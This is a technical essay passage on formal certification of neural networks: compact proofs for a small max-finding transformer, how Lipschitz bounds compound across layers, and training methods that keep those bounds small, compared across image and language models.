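The low-rank treatment of the scores saves no computation at this size. It takes 2²² operations and certifies 0.675, while multiplying out the matrices takes 2²¹ and certifies 0.702. The method would reduce computation only in a model whose vocabulary is much larger than its width, as in most language models. Even there, it would shorten only the part of the proof that deals with scores. The part that deals with copying would still take a number of operations proportional to v²·d, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it without multiplying out the matrices.

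The drop in certified accuracy from 0.675 to 0.284 probably overstates the loss from using the operator norm. Gross and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against the ratio σ1/σ2 of the score matrix. For proofs that use √2·σ1, the fitted line is 0.44 + 0.00020·σ1/σ2, which gives about 0.56 at the typical ratio of 620. The most likely explanation is that the proof with 0.284 also leaves out the averaging step, since omitting that step from the multiplied-out proof halves its accuracy. If so, using the operator norm instead of row differences lowers certified accuracy by only about 11 percentage points.

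There is no such doubt about the direct path. An accuracy of 0.000003 amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These are probably the inputs that repeat one number four times, except those with the few small numbers that the model fails to copy. The program checks inputs of this repeated form separately.

The operator norm is far too crude for the direct path. The entries of the path's 64 × 64 matrix average about 2.5 in absolute value, so its Frobenius norm is at least 163. Its rank is at most 32, so its operator norm σ1 is at least 163/√32, or about 29, and the bound on how much the path can change the comparison, √2·σ1, is at least 40. When the head attends fully to the right number, that number leads the others by only about 22 on average. A proof that uses this bound can't establish the answer, although the path's actual effect is small.

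### Is Frobenius the best cheap bound?

Gross and colleagues call the Frobenius norm the best bound they know on the largest singular value, among those that can be verified in less time than a full decomposition takes. This is too strong for individual matrices, because the row–column bound also needs only one pass over the entries and is much tighter for some matrices, such as the identity.

The row–column bound would not have rescued this proof, however. The paper's histograms show that the entries of the four remainders are close to normally distributed. For independent normal entries with the reported Frobenius norms, the bound is about 10 for each 64 × 32 factor and 4.5 for each 32 × 32 factor, almost the same as the Frobenius norms.

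Free hints allow a stronger bound. Let |A| be the matrix of absolute values of A, and let w be any vector of positive weights. Rescaled Gershgorin discs then give

σ1(A)² ≤ the largest value, over all j, of (|A|ᵀ·|A|·w)_j / w_j.

Checking this bound takes two matrix–vector products, which is much less compute than a decomposition, and finding good weights doesn't count towards the length of the proof. The best weights bring the bound down to the operator norm of |A|, which is at most the Frobenius norm of A.

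The gain is modest when a matrix looks like noise. For a matrix of this size with normal entries, the weighted bound is about 19% below the Frobenius norm. Over four factors, that would lower the 2,732 to roughly 1,200, which is still far too loose to be useful. In the worst case, a Hadamard matrix, there is no gain because the Frobenius, row–column and weighted bounds all equal √n times the norm.

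### Why unstructured errors compound

The actual error in the scores is small, but a proof that approximates each factor separately has to allow for the worst way the leftover errors could combine. Gross and colleagues call this compounding of structureless errors the main obstacle to short proofs.

Each entry of M is a sum over all paths through the three inner dimensions, so it has 32³ = 32,768 terms, each a product of four numbers. If the signs of these products are effectively random, most of them cancel, and the sum is about √32,768 = 181 times as large as a typical product. A bound that replaces every number by its absolute value must allow for a sum up to 32,768 times as large as a typical product. Each further matrix of width 32 widens the gap between the bound and the actual sum by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. In a model of width 4,096, that factor would be 64.

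Gross and colleagues tested how close the remainders are to noise by replacing their entries with random values from the same distribution. Over 100 samples, the largest row difference of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the trained matrices have a little structure, but it makes the error larger and would not help a proof.

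Multiplying the matrices out shows that the errors cancel, but a short proof is meant to avoid that calculation. Random-looking entries aren't enough to prove cancellation, because a sound bound has to hold for the actual matrices, and some matrices with the same distribution of entries have errors that add up instead.

Gross and colleagues treat poor bounds mainly as evidence of gaps in understanding, because a better explanation of the model should give a shorter or tighter proof. The fitted line supports this to some extent, since models with score matrices closer to rank one have tighter bounds at the same proof length (R² = 0.41). But they also speculate that many networks may have no short explanation of why random errors don't accumulate. Someone could then understand everything a model has learned to do and still be unable to prove it briefly. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees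 about the typical case, which would mean giving up soundness.

### What later work has scaled up

The proofs extended easily to longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, some with a vocabulary of 128. With a vocabulary of 64, the cubic proof certified accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for the three lengths, in under two minutes. Testing every input of length 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. These models still have one attention head and no other layers.

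Two follow-ups in 2024 dealt with feed-forward layers, which apply a non-linear function to each coordinate. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division. Earlier explanations left the feed-forward layer as a black box or listed its output for every input, which compresses nothing. The new explanation treats the layer as a form of numerical integration and gives error bounds in linear time, according to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*.

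Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention that learn to combine two elements of a group, such as two permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealised model from a proposed explanation. For each input, it compares the idealised model's margin with a bound on how far the trained model's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It ran three times faster than trying all inputs and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of these networks, and neither alone gave a useful bound by this method. This is the clearest case so far of a proof helping to judge an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs for that purpose, though Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.

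In all these cases, people had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the step with a crosscoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. Suppose the rebuilt activations before layer l are within ε of the true ones. If the layer has Lipschitz constant K, the error after it is at most

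K·ε + the difference between the layer's output on the rebuilt activations and the rebuilt output.

The first term requires a sound bound on a whole layer. Bounding the second term takes a lot of compute because features interact inside the layer, so the method approximates each neuron by its most important feature and bounds the effect of the others.

In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the most important feature accounted on average for only 30% of a neuron's total input. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80%, but the reconstruction loss rose by 20%. The bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the full model, and the paper describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models. The basic derivation also leaves out the interaction between positions in a text, which attention layers provide.

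*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves claims about small changes to one input instead of about all inputs. It passes the whole set of changed inputs through the transformer blocks, using a representation that exactly preserves the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, which norm-based bounds discard. The method can certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout the set, but not how often the model answers correctly on inputs outside it.

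## How bounds multiply across layers, and training models to keep them small

Gross and colleagues proved their results for models with a single attention layer. A certificate for a deeper model has to combine the bounds of all its layers, usually by multiplying them, so a modest overestimate in each layer becomes an enormous one for the whole network.

### Rules for chains and shortcuts

Suppose a layer g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g, and the next layer f has one of at most L_f. For any two inputs x and y,

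‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ L_f·‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L_f·L_g·‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product of the weight norms bounds the constant of a plain feed-forward network.

Transformers also have shortcuts, which add a block's output f(x) to its input x. If f has a constant of at most L, the triangle inequality gives

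‖x + f(x) − y − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)·‖x − y‖.

A transformer layer usually has one shortcut around its attention block and another around its feed-forward block. The bound for twelve layers is then a product of 24 factors, each 1 + L, where L is the block's Lipschitz constant. Even if every L is 1, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

The shortcut rule is exact if the block returns its input unchanged, because the sum is 2x. If the block returns −x, the sum is always zero, but the rule still gives 2. This cancellation occurs in practice in the SLL layer. Its correction term can have a constant of 2, so the rule gives 3, although the layer never increases the distance between two inputs.

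### Norm errors and misaligned directions

A product of norm bounds can be too large because the individual bounds are too large. For example, if twelve 64 × 64 matrices each have 64 equal, nonzero singular values, each matrix stretches every vector by the same factor, so the operator norm of their product equals the product of their operator norms. But the Frobenius norm overestimates each operator norm by a factor of √64 = 8, so the product of the Frobenius norms overestimates the operator norm of the product by a factor of 8¹², or about 7×10¹⁰.

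Gram iteration removes nearly all of this error. Each squaring replaces the remaining factor by its square root:

| Squarings per matrix | Overestimate per matrix | Overestimate for twelve matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6.9×10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 2.83 | 262,144 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 512 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 2.2 |

All 60 squarings together take about 16 million multiplications. Ten squarings per matrix would bring the factor for the whole chain down to 1.025.

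The product of the layers' norms can also be too large a bound when every norm is exact, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have norm 10, so multiplying their norms gives a bound of 100, but the product of the matrices is the identity, which has norm 1.

Such misalignment is common in high-dimensional spaces. Suppose twelve 4,096 × 4,096 matrices each have rank 64, non-zero singular values all equal to 1, and input and output directions chosen at random. Each matrix's output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace that hardly overlaps with the directions the next matrix passes on. A vector keeps at most about a quarter of its length at each of the eleven transitions, so the product has a norm of at most about 4⁻¹¹. The product rule gives a bound of 1, which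 is at least four million times too high.

Better estimates of the individual norms cannot reduce this error. Multiplying the matrices first would reveal it, as it does for the query–key product, but a network has non-linear steps between most of its matrices. Methods that analyse several layers together can tighten the bound, but they require more computation.

### Why ordinary training leaves tiny radii

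The worst-case attention bounds for pretrained GPT-2 and BERT exceed 3,300 times the norm of the value–output product for one head and 1,024 tokens. For a model with twelve layers, each with one such head and a value–output norm of 1, the bound is 3,301¹², or about 1.7×10⁴², ignoring the feed-forward blocks and normalisation. A margin of 10 then gives a certified radius of 4×10⁻⁴². Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers around 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so in practice the certificate covers only the input itself.

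Better bounds would help only up to a point, because ordinary training also produces steep networks. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certified radius for that image can be larger. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, even though its margin, by the radius formula, is only about 0.34.

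Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L reduces the constant to 1 but leaves every certified radius unchanged, because the margins shrink by the same factor. To enlarge the radii, training has to increase the margin relative to the constant.

### Training against the bound

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* describes a way to do this. The method adds an output that stands for "not certified". If class j has the highest score, the score of the extra output at radius ε is

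the largest value, over all rivals i, of score_i + ε·K_ij,

where K_ij bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of j and i. If class j still wins, no change of length ε or less can alter the answer.

The matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) gives the scores 4 and 2 at the input (1, 1), and the difference between the scores has a Lipschitz constant of 3.162. At ε = 0.5 the extra output's score is 2 + 0.5 × 3.162 = 3.58, which is below the top score of 4, so the answer is certified. At ε = 0.7 the extra output's score is 4.21, which is above 4, so the answer is not certified. Both results agree with the exact distance from the input to the nearest tie, which is 0.632.

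During training, the extra output is never the correct label. When it is the largest output, the loss is high, and gradient descent can lower the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing the norms that make up K_ij. A variant that worked better combines the ordinary classification loss with a penalty on the difference between the predictions with and without the extra output.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but the bound certified none of them at a radius of 36/255 (0.141). The globally robust network classified 77.0% correctly, and its certified accuracy, the share of images both classified correctly and certified, was 58.4%. It still classified 69.2% correctly under attacks within the same radius, so its true robust accuracy lies between 58.4% and 69.2%.

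The published constants are estimates because the norms come from power iteration, even after training. Tobler and colleagues showed that sound bounds can replace these estimates. Their certifier, which also avoids the bugs in the original program, lost at most 0.3 percentage points on the models they trained this way.

### The reply to the looseness objection

For ordinary networks, multiplying the layers' norms gives a bound too loose to certify anything, but training against the bound also reduces its slack. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* measures this slack by searching for pairs of inputs whose outputs differ as much as possible relative to the distance between the inputs. For any pair, that ratio is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

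| Data set | Product of norms | Steepest pair found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% |

The product is therefore at most about 1.2 times too high on MNIST and 2.1 times too high on Tiny ImageNet, assuming power iteration had converged. On CIFAR-10, using the lower figure would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%. The true constant is at least as large as the lower figure, so even a perfect global bound would raise accuracy by no more than these six points.

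The paper proves that a global constant need not, in principle, certify fewer images than local constants do. This responds to a second objection, that certificates should use local constants because a network may be steep only far from real data. The local constants found around test images were only 6% to 35% of the global bound. The proof starts with a finite set of points that local constants certify at radius ε. Two certified points with different answers must be more than 2ε apart, or their balls would overlap. If every location is given the answer of its nearest certified point, then every certified point is more than ε from the boundary where the answer changes.

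For two classes, let g be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 everywhere, so this global constant certifies all the original points. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but doesn't show that training can find it. In the experiments, though, the global method certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.3% for an earlier method that used local bounds in training and certification.

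### Layers that cannot stretch

Another approach is to build each layer so that its norm can't exceed 1. The product rule then gives a constant of 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of imposing the limit, which offer different guarantees.

The weakest method is a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖_F², which pulls all singular values towards 1. Training rarely brings the penalty to exactly zero, so the final norm may exceed 1 and needs its own upper bound.

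A stronger method computes W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula whose output always satisfies the limit. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths. If θ has rows (0, −1) and (0, 0), the formula gives a rotation by one radian. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers also use this method. These bounds are sound in exact arithmetic if the program evaluates the formula exactly. Dividing W by a power-iteration estimate of its norm does not guarantee the limit, and neither does truncating the exponential series without bounding the remainder.

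The third method starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that every step produces another orthogonal matrix. This method is also exact, apart from rounding error.

Orthogonal matrices also solve the alignment problem. They stretch all directions equally, so no direction is better or worse placed for the next layer. ReLU can undo this benefit because it sets negative numbers to zero. Many certified networks therefore use MinMax, which sorts the numbers in pairs and so preserves the vector's length. The globally robust networks reached higher certified accuracy with MinMax than with ReLU.

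Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the network needs a margin above 0.2 to certify a radius of 0.141, so the loss must reward margins of at least that size. More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight percentage points in certified accuracy from adding generated images.

### Penalties on attention weights

Limiting the norms of the weights is not enough to bound dot-product attention, because the bound also depends on the size of the inputs. *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless penalizes the largest singular values of W_Q, W_K and W_V to make image transformers harder to attack, estimating these values by power iteration at each training step.

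Under ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 2.79 percentage points against one standard attack and by 2.89 against another. These gains were measured against particular attacks and don't certify robustness, and the norms are estimates.

The local bound behind the method also needs a correction. For n tokens and a ball of radius δ around X, Hu and colleagues state that the constant is at most

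n·(n + 1)·(‖X‖_F + δ)²·‖W_V‖·(‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖ + 1).

This formula cannot hold as a bound for short inputs. With a single token, attention returns x·W_V, whose Lipschitz constant is ‖W_V‖, but the formula gives only 0.024·‖W_V‖ when W_Q is zero, ‖X‖_F is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. For inputs of realistic length, the formula is very loose. With 197 tokens of norm 27.7 and weight norms of 1, it exceeds 10¹⁰ for a single layer. The penalty may still be useful in training, but the formula cannot be used for certificates.

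### Transformers trained under norm limits

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the dot product but remove layer normalisation, cap the size of the token embeddings and limit the norm of every other weight matrix after each training step.

They also replace each shortcut x + f(x) with a weighted average. In a model with N layers and 2N shortcuts, the result is

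(1 − α)·x + α·f(x), with α = 1/(2N).

A weighted residual connection, (1 − α)·x + α·f(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − α + α·L, where L is the constant of the block f. If L is 1, the bound stays at 1 however many layers there are. If every block has a constant of 2 and α is 1/24, a 12-layer model with two blocks per layer has a bound of (1 + 1/24)²⁴, or about 2.7. With ordinary residual connections, x + f(x), the bound would be 3²⁴, or about 280 billion.

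Newhouse and colleagues bound attention by dividing the scores by d_k instead of √d_k and measuring changes by the token that moves most. This measure avoids the √n growth of the Euclidean bounds because attention averages the tokens' movements, and an average cannot be longer than the longest movement. The resulting bound still depends on the size of the activations, so the program first bounds the activations layer by layer.

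One way to limit the weights uses the Muon optimiser, whose updates can have a known maximum norm. Suppose each step shrinks W by a factor of 1 − λη and adds an update of norm at most η. If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ before the step, then afterwards it is at most

(1/λ)·(1 − λη) + η = 1/λ.

Ordinary weight decay therefore guarantees that the norm stays within its limit, without anyone measuring it. A second method, the spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the large singular values. It applies x − a·x³ and then x + a·x³ to all the singular values at once. With a = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but leaves one of 0.1 almost unchanged. The paper proves that a suitable value of a always keeps the norm within its limit. A third method, spectral normalisation, divides the weight matrix by a power-iteration estimate of its norm and has no such guarantee.

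The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text.

| Norm limit per matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | Spectral soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
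| None | Standard model | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Keeping the bound at 10 reduces accuracy by almost half. The model that matches the standard one's accuracy needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful. Most of that bound must come from attention. With a norm limit of 16, each feed-forward block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 256, and the averaging rule then limits their combined contribution to about 10⁵⁵ at any depth. The attention bound is much larger because it allows for activations that grow in every layer, although the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

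On a smaller task, text by Shakespeare, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracies for either task. They measure vectors by the root mean square of the entries, so converting a constant for d inputs and v output scores to a Euclidean one multiplies it by √(v/d).

The stated bounds are not fully sound either. Spectral normalisation relies on estimated norms, and the printed rule for feed-forward blocks contains a small error. The model divides its activation function, GeLU, by GeLU's maximum slope of 1.1289, so the scaled function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The rule then divides by 1.1289 again. For the model with a bound of 10, correcting this raises the bound by about 6%. Upper bounds on the norms of the final weights could replace the estimates.

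### Certified accuracy with and without attention

Image classifiers can be compared directly because many papers report certified accuracy at the same Euclidean radius, 36/255. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) collects results for CertViT, which uses L2 attention, and for several convolutional networks. The paper's own model, also called LipShiFT, is derived from a vision transformer but replaces attention with an operation that shifts some channels to neighbouring positions in the image. This shift cannot increase the Euclidean norm of the input.

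Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. LiResNet and CHORD LiResNet are convolutional networks with shortcuts. "Generated" means training included artificial images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipShiFT, generated | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | – |
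| SLL | 73.3 / 65.8 | 46.5 / 36.5 | – |
| LiResNet, generated | 82.1 / 70.0 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |
| CHORD LiResNet, generated | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

CertViT, the only model here with attention, is about as accurate as LipShiFT on unchanged images, but its certified accuracy is far lower. The gap may come from a looser bound rather than from CertViT being easier to fool, because the Lipschitz constant of L2 attention grows with the number of tokens. The small dot-product transformers that Havens and colleagues certified reached at most 20.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a radius of only 0.05.

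LipShiFT's figures need more caution than they appear to in the table. Menon and colleagues estimate the norms by power iteration and then multiply the model's constant by 1 minus the dropout rate, the share of values that training sets to zero at random. They don't prove that this is valid, and dropout is normally switched off when a model is used. At a dropout rate of 0.6, the correction makes every radius 2.5 times as large. In their tests, that rate gave the highest certified accuracy and the lowest ordinary accuracy, which they attribute to the correction.

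Attacks have not contradicted the totals. On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT without generated images classified 65.0% of images correctly under attack, which is above its claimed certified accuracy of 63.2%. But these attacks can't replace the missing proof, because they may have missed a counterexample.

Menon and colleagues state constants of 192.0 for CIFAR-10, 47.7 for CIFAR-100 and 26.69 for Tiny ImageNet. With generated images, the CIFAR-10 constant more than doubled to 427.2, yet certified accuracy rose by two points, so the margins must have grown by an even larger factor.

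Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

### Reduced precision in LipNeXt

Some recent work on large certified models avoids attention altogether. LipNeXt, which its developers have scaled to billions of parameters, uses layers of the form

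x → Rᵀ·S(R·x),

where R is an orthogonal matrix and S shifts values between positions in the image. Both preserve length, so the layer has a constant of exactly 1. The optimiser keeps R orthogonal throughout training.

Brau and colleagues are concerned that LipNeXt uses reduced precision to make this less computationally expensive. The Lipschitz constant of 1 then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, and an exact certification formula cannot correct for a matrix that is no longer orthogonal.

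Rounding a number to eight significant binary digits, as one common 16-bit format does, can change it by up to one part in 256. Rounding every entry of a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix therefore changes the matrix by at most √1,024/256 = 0.125 in Frobenius norm. Without further measurement, the guaranteed bound on its operator norm rises from 1 to 1.125, and the product of these bounds over 50 such matrices is about 360. The actual error is probably far smaller because rounding errors tend to cancel, but a certificate can't include this cancellation because it isn't guaranteed.

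Running Gram iteration on the stored matrices after training would give a sound bound on their norms, whatever arithmetic the optimiser used. Ten squarings bring the bound for a matrix of this size to within 0.4% of its norm, so the product of the bounds for 50 matrices would exceed the product of their norms by at most about 18%. Rounding errors while the network runs would still need a separate allowance of the kind Murray derives.
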